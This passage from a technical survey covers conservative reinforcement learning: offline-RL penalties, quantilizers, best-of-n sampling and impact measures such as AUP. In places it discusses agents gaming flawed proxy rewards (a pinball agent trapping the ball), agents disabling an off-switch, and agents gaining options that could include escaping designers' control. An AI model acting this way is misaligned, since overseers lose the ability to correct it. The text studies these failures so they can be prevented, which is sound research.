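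EDAC's uncertainty penalty also behaves much like anchoring. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions (slopes of equal length, spread evenly over all directions), the standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates at distance $k$ from a recorded action is $k/\sqrt{d}$ for a robot with $d$ joints. So the diversity term creates disagreement that grows with distance from the recorded actions, whether or not the estimates are getting worse. Unlike anchoring, though, it lets a policy stay near any recorded action instead of near their average. The policies also move further from the data than the comparison with anchoring might suggest. On the medium datasets, EDAC and SAC-N chose actions further from the recorded ones than the leading method of the time did.

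### Conservative Q-learning, between the two

That leading method was conservative Q-learning, or CQL, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020. It adds to the usual training error of the value network the term

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big),$$

where $\mu$ is approximately the policy that the current estimates favor. Training lowers the estimates of actions that $\mu$ would choose and raises those of the recorded actions.

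When there are few enough actions to list, one can solve for the result by setting the derivative to zero. With $y(s,a)$ for the unpenalized target,

$$Q(s,a)=y(s,a)-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\mu(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)}-1\right).$$

Like an uncertainty penalty, CQL lowers the estimated value, but the amount depends on the density ratio, which measures distance from the reference policy. In the example of the doctors who give drug B to 10% of patients, if $\mu$ always picks B, the density ratio is 10 and the estimate for B falls by $4.5\alpha$, whether there are a hundred records or a million. CQL therefore shares anchoring's main weakness, a penalty that doesn't shrink as evidence accumulates. Fujimoto and Gu likewise classify CQL as a limit on divergence from the data, built into the value estimate.

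CQL differs usefully from TD3+BC because its penalty enters the value estimates, so it also lowers the value of earlier steps that lead to unusual actions. TD3+BC's penalty only affects the choice of action in the current state. Combining CQL with an ensemble didn't help. Its score on Hopper's medium data fell from 61.9 to 43.7 with 100 networks instead of two.

### ReBRAC and the scores

In *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) added improvements from other methods to TD3+BC. Their version, ReBRAC, penalizes the squared distance both when choosing actions and in the training target for the value networks, with a separate weight for each. The other changes are unrelated to the penalty: deeper networks, larger training batches for the running robots, a higher discount factor for mazes, and layer normalization, which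 rescales the signals inside a network.

The table gives scores by data grade, averaged over the three robots. The figures for TD3+BC and ReBRAC come from Tarasov and colleagues, who tuned both methods for each dataset. The rest come from An and colleagues. SAC is the unpenalized method. Training times are per step, relative to CQL on the same machine.

| Data grade | Imitation | SAC | TD3+BC | ReBRAC | CQL | SAC-N | EDAC |
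|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 14 | 14 | 19 | 14 | 27 | 23 |
| Medium | 56 | 19 | 64 | 83 | 63 | 85 | 87 |
| Medium-replay | 25 | 3 | 56 | 75 | 69 | 81 | 83 |
| Full-replay | 51 | 52 | 88 | 97 | 91 | 94 | 97 |
| Medium-expert | 63 | 10 | 96 | 107 | 100 | 111 | 111 |
| Expert | 103 | 0 | 104 | 106 | 104 | 108 | 111 |
| All 18 datasets | 50 | 16 | 70 | 81 | 74 | 84 | 85 |
| Value networks | none | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10–500 | 10–50 |
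| Training time | – | 0.56 | 0.16 | not given | 1 | 1.15 (500 networks) | 0.81 |

The ensembles' lead over TD3+BC is largest on medium and medium-replay data, at 20 points or more, and smallest on expert data. This fits the theory, in which anchoring does little harm only if the reference policy is good. ReBRAC closes most of the gap on medium data but remains 8 points behind EDAC on medium-replay. On random data, TD3+BC does no better than SAC with no penalty, so the anchor does not help.

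Small differences between these scores mean little because the papers trained and averaged differently. An and colleagues trained for 3 million steps and averaged four runs, while Tarasov and colleagues trained for 1 million and averaged ten runs that they hadn't used for tuning. SAC-N may also be hard to reproduce. An and colleagues got 100.3 with it on Hopper's medium data, but its score in a later library of reimplementations, as listed in *UNIQ*, is 40.8.

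On other tasks the ranking changes. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. SAC-N and EDAC score 0 on the medium and large mazes, while ReBRAC averages 77 over all six maze datasets. Ensembles can still do well here, since MSG, which trains each of its 64 networks on its own target rather than a shared minimum, averages 80.5. With a simulated hand, EDAC fails even on expert demonstrations, scoring 0.2 at hammering a nail, against 134 for ReBRAC and 126 for plain imitation. A robotics team that has good demonstrations of a delicate task would be better off anchoring the policy to them.

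Tarasov and colleagues also removed ReBRAC's components one at a time. The full method averaged 72.2 across the running, maze and hand tasks, and a tuned TD3+BC averaged 58.3. Without the penalty on the choice of action, the score fell to 11.4, so the method depends on this anchor. Removing the new penalty on the value networks lowered the score by only 0.7 points, while removing layer normalization lowered it by 34. Other researchers had found that layer normalization keeps value networks from extrapolating to absurd values, the problem both penalties are meant to solve. EDAC didn't use layer normalization, so the table compares an anchor with improved networks against an ensemble with older ones, and doesn't show how much of the result is due to the penalty.

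### Penalties on a learned simulator

Another family of methods first learns a model of the environment, a network that predicts the next state and reward, and then trains the policy on imagined experience. An ensemble of such models provides the uncertainty estimate. MOPO, a 2020 method by Yu and colleagues, subtracts it from the reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ is the spread of the models' predictions. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, uses a threshold instead. When the models disagree too much about a step, the imagined episode moves to an absorbing halt state with a large negative reward. MOPO allows a risky step if the reward is high enough, and MOReL in effect forbids it.

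When An and colleagues reran MOReL, it averaged 31 on random data, better than any other method in the table. It averaged only 50 on expert data, half of what imitation achieves. Random data cover many movements, which helps a model learn how the robot responds. Expert data cover only the narrow range of states an expert passes through, so they give a model few examples of what happens after a mistake.

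Methods that use these penalties collapsed when Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model with the simulator's exact physics. The usual explanation is that the penalties keep the policy away from situations that the model predicts badly, which implies that the methods should have done better once there were no prediction errors to penalize.

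The cause is the short length of the imagined episodes. Prediction errors accumulate, so methods such as MOPO start from a recorded state and imagine only a few steps. The value of each step depends on the estimated value of the state that follows. Some states, called edge-of-reach states, can be reached from the data only on the last imagined step. Their values are used to update the step before, but no imagined step starts from them, so training never corrects their own values. Any overestimate there persists and spreads backward, just as it does for actions outside a fixed dataset.

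With a learned model, the edge-of-reach states tend to be the ones where the models disagree, so a penalty for model error happened to suppress the inflated values. With a perfect model, the penalty vanishes and the inflated values remain. Sims and colleagues fixed this with an EDAC-style ensemble of value networks, which works with both learned and perfect models. MOPO's $u$ tracked the error in the predicted next state, but an uncertainty penalty has to track the error in the quantity being maximized, which here is the value.

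### Adapting the penalty to the state

Recent methods try to make the penalty strong only where data are thin. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Distribution guided Q-learning for offline reinforcement learning*, argue that ensembles take a lot of computation and are not diverse enough. They instead train a generative model on the returns in the dataset, sample from it to estimate how much an action's value varies, and heavily penalize only the most uncertain actions. Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole distribution of returns and lower its tails more than its middle, because extreme outcomes are rare in the data. They tested this on an inventory-management task rather than on robots.

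*UNIQ* subtracts ensemble disagreement from the value of the next state and also uses it to adjust how optimistic its value estimates are. Its base method, IQL, evaluates only recorded actions and sets a state's value to an average over them that is skewed toward the good ones. *UNIQ* reduces this skew where the networks disagree, which moves the value toward what the reference policy would achieve. It measures how large the disagreement is by comparing it with the size of the value errors on a held-out fifth of the data.

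*UNIQ*'s final policy imitates recorded actions with weights that grow exponentially with their estimated advantage. This is the exact solution of the anchored objective, so *UNIQ* combines an uncertainty penalty on values with an anchor on actions. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, combine the two more directly by subtracting the standard deviation across the critic networks from TD3+BC's training target, and report improvements over TD3+BC alone.

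*UNIQ* averages 85.2 on nine of the D4RL datasets, better than IQL (81.6) and TD3+BC (76.4). It trails ReBRAC (89.7) and EDAC (92.9), which don't adapt their penalty weights from state to state, so adaptive conservatism hasn't yet beaten a well-tuned fixed penalty on this benchmark.

### Tuning without trials

"Well-tuned" hides the problem that Buckman and colleagues raised, since researchers usually tune these methods by running candidate policies in the simulator.

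Tarasov and colleagues measured how much trying more settings improves the score. On the running robots, ReBRAC's expected score is 62 with one penalty setting picked at random and 76 with the best of ten. That 14-point gain is more than three times the gap between ReBRAC and EDAC in the table. With only one try, IQL does better, with an expected score of 65. The best weights also vary a great deal. For Hopper, the best weight for the penalty on the choice of action was a hundred times larger with expert data than with random data.

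Uncertainty penalties are no easier to set. In *UNIQ*'s tests, $\kappa=1$ gave 77.4 on Walker2d's medium data but 13.7 on Hopper's medium-replay data, where $\kappa=0$ gave 58.1. Across the four datasets in that test, the best single value of $\kappa$ was zero, which means subtracting nothing. The exact numbers are not very reliable, because these were single runs and the full method scored 59.3 on the Hopper dataset in this test but 101.6 in the main results. EDAC's diversity weight seems easier to set. One setting worked for five of Hopper's six data grades, though An and colleagues had chosen the number of networks by trying several.

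The records offer some guidance. Fujimoto and Gu suggest strengthening the anchor if the value estimates grow without limit during training, which one can see without any trials. They also suggest weakening it if the policy performs like the one that collected the data, but checking that requires running the policy or estimating its performance from the records. *UNIQ* selects $\kappa$ with held-out data, which can reveal a poor fit to recorded behavior but contain no outcomes for the unrecorded actions that the penalty is meant to control.

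Even a good setting doesn't guarantee a good policy. Fujimoto and Gu found that, for every method they tested that trains on fixed data, the policy's performance varied widely between episodes and between late stages of training. TD3 trained by interacting with the environment varied much less. Averaging over several runs hides this variation, and someone who can deploy only one policy, without testing it first, may get a bad one.

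## Quantilizers: sampling from the better actions of a trusted distribution

In the robot benchmarks the recorded rewards were correct, and policies failed because the data were sparse. Quantilizers address cases where the reward is a proxy that leaves out something the designers care about, so even a perfect estimate of it would be misleading. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed them in a 2016 paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, gives the example of a program that is given the task of making money on the stock market and does not take into account whether it causes a crash.

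A quantilizer ranks actions by proxy reward, keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the reference policy's choices, and samples from those in the reference policy's proportions. If the reference policy is the behavior of human traders, a 0.1-quantilizer picks a trade at random from the most profitable tenth of the trades people make. With $q=1$, it imitates the traders. As $q$ approaches 0, it approaches always picking the highest-scoring action the reference policy ever takes.

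Suppose the doctors give drug B to 10% of patients and B has the higher estimate. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ gives B to 20% of patients, one with $q=0.2$ gives it to half, and one with $q=0.1$ gives it to everyone. Only the ranking matters, so the result is the same whether the estimate for B is one point higher or a thousand. Under a KL penalty, a larger overestimate shifts the policy further toward B.

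### Why the hidden cost grows by at most 1/q

Write $c(a)\ge 0$ for the hidden cost of an action, meaning the harm that the proxy reward leaves out, and $Q_q(a)$ for the probability that the quantilizer takes the action. Above the cutoff, $Q_q(a)$ is exactly $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q$. Below the cutoff it is zero, and an action right at the cutoff gets the probability that remains, which is never more than $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q$. Therefore

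$$\begin{aligned}
Q_q(a)&\le \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q &&\text{for every action,}\\
Q_q(a)\,c(a)&\le \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a)/q &&\text{because } c(a)\ge 0,\\
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim Q_q}[c(a)]&\le \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[c(a)] &&\text{after summing over actions.}
\end{aligned}$$

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

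Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how fast the proxy reward rises. Suppose the profits on human trades follow an exponential distribution with a mean of \$1,000, so most are small and a few are large. The best fraction $q$ of trades then earns \$1,000 × (1 + ln(1/q)) on average. Suppose also that the average human trade does others \$50 of harm, which the proxy ignores.

| $q$ | Average profit | Hidden cost, at most | Guaranteed net value |
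|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | \$1,000 | \$50 | \$950 |
| 0.1 | \$3,303 | \$500 | \$2,803 |
| 0.05 | \$3,996 | \$1,000 | \$2,996 |
| 0.01 | \$5,605 | \$5,000 | \$605 |

The guarantee is best at $q=0.05$. At about $q=0.011$ the possible extra cost cancels the gain in profit, and below that, imitation has the better guarantee. The costs in the table are worst cases, though. If harm were unrelated to profit, the cost would stay at \$50 for every $q$. It reaches \$5,000 at $q=0.01$ only if the most profitable 1% of trades cause all the harm, which could happen if the largest profits came from manipulating the market.

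### The best guarantee against an unknown cost

Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal if one knows nothing about the hidden cost except that it averages at most $k$ under the reference policy. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the argument and extends it. Take any policy $\pi$ and find the action with the largest density ratio, $t$. In the worst case, that action carries the entire hidden cost. If the reference policy takes it with probability $p$, it can cost $k/p$ each time and the reference average is still only $k$. The new policy takes it with probability $tp$, so it pays $tk$. What $\pi$ can guarantee is therefore

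$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[\hat r(a)]-k\,\max_a\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

Among policies that make no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the reference policy does, the quantilizer has the highest proxy reward, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows. No strategy therefore has a better guarantee than the quantilizer with the right $q$. A policy that ever takes an action the reference policy never takes has no guarantee.

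The formula is an anchoring penalty, with the largest density ratio as the distance and $k$ as the weight. It contains no estimate of how uncertain any particular action is. *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment* describes the same reasoning as a game against an adversary with limited power to deceive, who can either make one very bad option look very good or make many good options look a little worse. Randomizing is a good defense because the adversary can't make every option very misleading at once.

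Suppose the reference policy takes 1,000 actions equally often, and their average hidden cost is at most 0.05. A single action could then have a hidden cost of 50 if the others had none. Taking the top-ranked action therefore risks a hidden cost of 50, while choosing at random among the best 100 risks 0.5 on average. An uncertainty penalty based on the limit for each action doesn't help here, because the limit is 50 for all of them. Buckman and colleagues derived anchoring by loosening an uncertainty penalty, but they started from separate error bounds for single actions. In this example, the known limit is on the average, which means the hidden costs of all 1,000 actions add up to at most 50. The anchored policy does better because it uses this limit on the total, which is lost when the average is converted into a separate bound for each action.

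However, the guarantee can be very loose. Ordinary measurement noise also counts as a hidden cost when it makes an action look too good. With normal noise of standard deviation 1, overestimates average 0.40 if underestimates count as zero, so the bound allows an average of 40 in the top 1%. The actual average overestimate there can't exceed 2.7, even if noise alone decides the ranking. Knowing how the errors are distributed can therefore give a much tighter bound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results on how the true reward of the top-scoring options changes as the cutoff rises. Their true reward keeps improving when true reward has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, meaning that extreme values of it are more common, and can fall when the error has a much heavier tail.

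Carey points out that many methods that combine imitation with optimization have no such guarantee. When actions are continuous, the reference policy gives any exact action zero probability, so a policy that outputs a single action has an infinite density ratio. TD3+BC, the anchored robot-control method, produces such a policy. The worst case is rather artificial, since it requires one exact joint command to cause unlimited harm while its neighbors cause none. If harm changes gradually between similar actions, staying near recorded actions offers some protection.

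### When the proxy also overlooks benefits

So far the proxy has overlooked only harms. Carey lets the hidden part of the reward be positive as well, while still assuming that it averages at least $-k$ under the reference policy. The best strategy then depends on which limits the hidden reward has:

| Hidden reward of any action | Strategy with the best guarantee | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
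| At most $c$, with no lower limit | Quantilizer | $\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\hat r]-\frac{k}{q}-\frac{1-q}{q}c$ |
| At least $-c$, with no upper limit | Imitation or plain optimization | the larger of $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]-k$ and $\max_a\hat r(a)-c$ |
| No limits | Imitation | $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]-k$ |

In the trading example, allowing hidden benefits of up to \$100 per trade lowers the guarantee at $q=0.1$ from \$2,803 to \$1,903. Benefits from the less profitable trades can offset larger harms from the most profitable tenth, so the average across human trades can look harmless even though that tenth is worse than before.

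If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the trades a quantilizer discards could have enormous ones. Every trade it keeps could then do the maximum harm $c$ without affecting the human average much. Plain optimization also loses at most $c$ and earns more profit, so it has the better guarantee. If $c$ is large, imitation beats both.

Quantilizers therefore suit tasks where people's low-scoring actions have no important value that the score misses. This is a substantial assumption. For example, a doctor's long conversation with a patient may score badly on cost but keep the patient alive.

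### Carey's three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately flawed proxy rewards:

| Game | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | What an optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | how far right the car is | reaching the finish quickly | stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | average forward lean | staying up and moving forward | leaned forward and fell over |
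| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | trapped the ball between two bumpers |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a network to imitate them. The results cover values of $q$ from 0.5 down to 0.01, with five random seeds for each value.

The quantilizers got more true reward than the optimizers in all three games, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. The 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation in Hopper, while those with larger $q$ did barely better. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The paper's abstract says that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but it did so consistently only against the optimizers.

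The theory had predicted a different order. The guarantee requires the hidden reward to have an upper limit, which is true only in Video Pinball, where the penalty is never positive. Hopper probably went well because people who leaned further forward also tended to score higher on the true reward, so selecting by the proxy favored good demonstrations.

Small samples may explain some of the failures. The best 1% of the demonstrations is 38 for Hopper, nine for Mountain Car and about four for Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a network. In Video Pinball, a smaller $q$ didn't reliably raise even the proxy reward, so the networks evidently failed to reproduce the demonstrations they were trained on. The guarantee assumes that one can sample from the top fraction exactly, so the experiments test imitation of a few selected demonstrations more than they test the guarantee.

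### Long sequences and dangerous tails

MIRI's announcement concedes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a 0.1-quantilizer makes ten trades in a row and chooses each one separately. Each trade can be 10 times as likely as under the human policy, so a particular sequence of ten can be $10^{10}$ times as likely. If each trade does its own separate harm, the total still grows at most tenfold. But if the danger lies in a combination, such as ten unusual orders that together crash the market, the guarantee is worthless. (KL penalties also accumulate over long episodes.)

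A quantilizer can instead rank whole sequences of actions and sample from the best tenth, which restores the factor of 10 but gives up most of the benefit. Suppose a tenth of human trades are especially profitable. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses ten trades separately makes ten of these profitable trades. If it samples from the best tenth of human ten-trade sequences, it makes only 2.8 on average, compared with 1 for plain imitation.

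The reference policy may also include rare but dangerous actions. If one human trade in 10,000 would crash the market, a 0.1-quantilizer causes a crash at most once in 1,000 trades. With $q=0.001$ the limit rises to once in 10, and with $q=0.0001$ every trade could cause a crash. This risk is hard to measure beforehand, because a sample of 1,000 trades would contain no crash 90% of the time. A network trained to imitate people adds further risk because it gives some probability to actions that no person would take.

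A more radical objection is that a quantilizer is just an optimizer whose plans must have short descriptions. Let $q=2^{-n}$ and fix a list of several times $2^n$ random samples from the reference policy. At least one sample almost certainly belongs to the top fraction $q$, and its position in the list can be written in slightly more than $n$ bits. An optimizer restricted to plans with descriptions of about that length could choose this sample, so it would score about as well as the quantilizer. Conversely, suppose the reference policy amounts to running random computer programs. Any plan with an $n$-bit description then has a probability of very roughly $2^{-n}$, and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller $q$ will choose only plans that score at least as well. By this reasoning, sampling from the top millionth of plans corresponds to optimizing over descriptions of about 20 bits. The worry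 is that a short program can itself search for a much better and more dangerous plan.

However, the equivalence concerns only proxy reward, and two policies with the same proxy reward can have very different hidden costs. Its second half also needs a reference policy that spreads its probability over all programs. Human behavior doesn't do this, since a person can be far less likely to launch a harmful program than the program's length would suggest. MIRI relies on this difference in its announcement when it argues that a quantilizer need not hand its decisions to a maximizer, as long as the reference policy makes doing so rare enough.

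Quantilizers therefore offer little protection without a trustworthy reference policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers over a uniform distribution among the decision rules that tend to seek power, meaning roughly that they favor choices that keep many outcomes achievable.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models routinely use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-$n$ sampling, although the *Quantilization* page on the forum LessWrong describes the quantilizer itself as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. The model without this selection step is the reference policy. According to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues,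 2024), Llama 2's developers trained that model further on answers chosen this way.

If no two answers have the same score, the probability that best-of-$n$ returns answer $y$ is

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=F(y)^n-F^-(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the chance that one sample scores at most as high as $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. In words, all $n$ samples must score no higher than $y$, and at least one of them must be $y$.

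Best-of-$n$ can choose an answer only if it is among the $n$ samples, and the chance of that is at most $n$ times the answer's reference probability. The quantilizer's bound on hidden cost therefore applies with $n$ in place of $1/q$. Unlike the quantilizer, best-of-$n$ has no sharp cutoff, and the best of ten samples falls outside the top tenth 35% of the time. In the trading example, best-of-10 earns \$2,929 on average and the 0.1-quantilizer \$3,303, with the same \$500 limit on hidden cost. Drawing 1,000 samples and choosing at random among the best 100 comes closer to the quantilizer, but takes a hundred times as many samples.

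The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference policy has a simple bound,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Suppose that each answer is very rare, and let $u$ be the share of reference answers that score below the chosen one. The density ratio at $u$ is $nu^{n-1}$, so its logarithm is $\ln n+(n-1)\ln u$. Under best-of-$n$, $\ln u$ averages $-1/n$, which gives the bound $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. This is 1.40 nats for $n=10$ and 3.62 for $n=100$. A quantilizer with $q=1/n$ has a KL divergence of $\ln n$ if the cutoff doesn't split an answer, which is 2.30 nats for $n=10$ and 4.61 for $n=100$.

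The formula is not always exact, although researchers had long treated it as if it were. Beirami and colleagues showed this with a model that has only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Best-of-$n$ can at most make the better answer certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to be sampled twice, which is usually true of long answers but not of yes-or-no answers. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is about 0.02 nats for $n=100$ and $\delta$ of one in a million.

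Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to infinitely many possible answers and used it to limit how much proxy reward best-of-$n$ can gain. If the reward under the reference policy has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\left(\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right)}.$$

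With $\sigma=1$, the limit on the gain is 2.69 for $n=100$, close to the actual gain of 2.51 for a normal distribution, and 3.44 for $n=1{,}000$. Taking ten times as many samples thus raises this limit by less than one standard deviation, while the limit on the hidden cost becomes ten times as large. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) combines the two kinds of conservatism by adding pessimism to best-of-$n$ to reduce reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high proxy reward without doing what the designers want.

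## Impact measures: staying close to what doing nothing would leave possible

A quantilizer needs examples of trustworthy behavior to sample from, and for a new robot there may be none. Impact measures use doing nothing as the reference policy, which is always available. They penalize a robot for making the world differ from how it would have been if the robot had stayed still. The penalty is meant to protect the things designers want left alone but can't list in full when they specify a task.

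A KL penalty wouldn't work if the reference policy were to do nothing, because any policy that ever did something would be infinitely far from it. Impact measures compare the consequences of actions instead of their probabilities.

### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward function. Correcting the reward function afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. Damage like this hinders many goals, probably including the one the designers had in mind. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), therefore penalizes the robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which can be chosen at random.

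Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total reward the robot could collect for auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and pursued that goal as well as possible from then on. Write $\varnothing$ for doing nothing for one step. The robot then maximizes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $R$ is the reward the designers wrote down and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The denominator is a scaling term. It turns the penalty into a fraction of what the robot could achieve after a step of inaction, so that multiplying all the auxiliary rewards by ten changes nothing.

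Suppose a robot can take a shortcut across the factory floor that knocks over a can of paint:

| Auxiliary goal | Value after doing nothing | Value after the shortcut | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the floor clean | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Assemble widgets | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Reach the loading dock | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 15 | 7 |

The penalty is 7/20, or 0.35, times $\lambda$. With the paper's default of $\lambda=0.67$, the penalty for the shortcut is 0.23. A detour that leaves all three values unchanged has no penalty, so the robot takes the shortcut only if its reward is at least 0.23 higher than the detour's. Getting closer to the loading dock also counts as a change, even though it is an improvement.

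The scaling term also gives $\lambda$ an upper limit. If the episode ends when the robot finishes its task, the robot can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, so all the values fall to zero and the fraction is 1. A robot that earns a reward of 1 for finishing is left with $1-\lambda$, so for $\lambda>1$ it never finishes.

### An anchor and a set of guesses

AUP is a form of anchoring that measures the distance between sets of achievable values. Unlike a KL penalty, which discourages rare actions even when they are harmless, it penalizes actions for being consequential, however common they are. Like the other anchoring penalties, AUP's doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

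One can also read the auxiliary goals as guesses about the true reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, make this precise with a robot that doesn't know the true reward but has a probability distribution over candidates. At each step there is a chance $p$ that the designers reveal the true reward, and from then on the robot maximizes it. Until that happens, the best policy maximizes

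$$\bar R(s)-\frac{p}{1-p}\Big[\bar V(s^{\varnothing})-\bar V(s)\Big],$$

with future rewards discounted by an extra factor of $1-p$. Here $\bar R$ is the average of the candidate rewards, and $\bar V(s)$ is the average, over the candidates, of the most the robot could earn from state $s$. The state $s^{\varnothing}$ is where the world would be if the robot had done nothing since the start. If $p$ is 1%, the weight on lost options is about 0.01; if it is 10%, the weight is 0.11.

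This formula resembles AUP but differs in two ways. First, $\bar V(s^{\varnothing})$ is the same whatever the robot does, so deleting it would not change the best policy. Uncertainty about the goal is therefore a reason to keep options open, but not to stay close to inaction. Second, the formula has no absolute value, so it rewards the robot for gaining options, which could include escaping the designers' control. The absolute value in AUP has to be justified by a separate concern, that people should remain able to correct the robot. The formula also averages over the candidate rewards, whereas a pessimistic formula would use the worst of them.

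In the same paper, Turner and colleagues tested AUP on 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards, which the robot began to pursue at step 10. AUP beat an unpenalized robot on 78% of them in a gridworld with a crate that is easy to push into a corner. In a gridworld with a person walking back and forth, AUP had a slightly higher average but did better on only 49% of the rewards, so preserving the ability to pursue some random goals doesn't guarantee much about others.

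### Compared with what?

"Doing nothing" can mean several things. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate the choice of baseline, the state used for comparison, from the choice of how to measure the distance to it. Their own measure, relative reachability, counts how many states have become harder to get to. In a world without chance, let $\rho(x;y)=\gamma^{n}$ if the shortest way from state $x$ to state $y$ takes $n$ steps, and 0 if there is no way. With $\gamma=0.99$, a state ten steps away scores 0.90. For a current state $s$ and a baseline state $s'$, the penalty is

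$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal S}\max\big(\rho(s';y)-\rho(s;y),\,0\big),$$

where $\mathcal S$ is the set of all states. This is roughly AUP with one auxiliary goal per state and no penalty for improvements. Averaging over all states matters. A simpler penalty, which checks only whether the robot can get back to the baseline state, reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act. After breaking one vase, a robot could then break a hundred more for free.

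Using the *starting state* as the baseline is the obvious choice, but it makes the robot resist changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry diner. A robot with this baseline takes the dish off the belt because eating the sushi is irreversible.

The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the robot had never acted. The diner now gets the sushi, but the robot may undo its own work. Suppose it earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it exists. After collecting the reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt to stop being penalized for the deviation, which is known as offsetting.

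*Stepwise inaction*, which AUP uses, compares the robot's latest action with skipping only that action. The robot is then penalized only once for each change, so it has no reason to undo it. However, a vase dropped from a tall building is still intact one step later, so the method has to simulate what happens next if the robot does nothing more.

Even such simulations don't prevent all delayed harm. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, inaction would lead to a broken vase, so closing the door brings no benefit. They recommend going back to the inaction baseline, under which the robot does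 close the door.

That brings back offsetting. Rewarding the robot for every step in which its task remains complete could prevent this, but Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that rewards large enough to do so may also outweigh the penalty for real harm, and that they give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that no existing baseline allows useful offsetting while preventing the harmful kind.

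### Five tests

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli compared variants of AUP in five small gridworlds:

- *Options*: reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner;
- *Damage*: reach a goal without bumping into a person;
- *Correction*: don't disable an off-switch, even though the robot will shut down before it can reach the goal;
- *Offset*: save a vase from a conveyor belt and don't put it back;
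- *Interference*: reach a goal without blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalizing only decreases | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
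| AUP without a simulator | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

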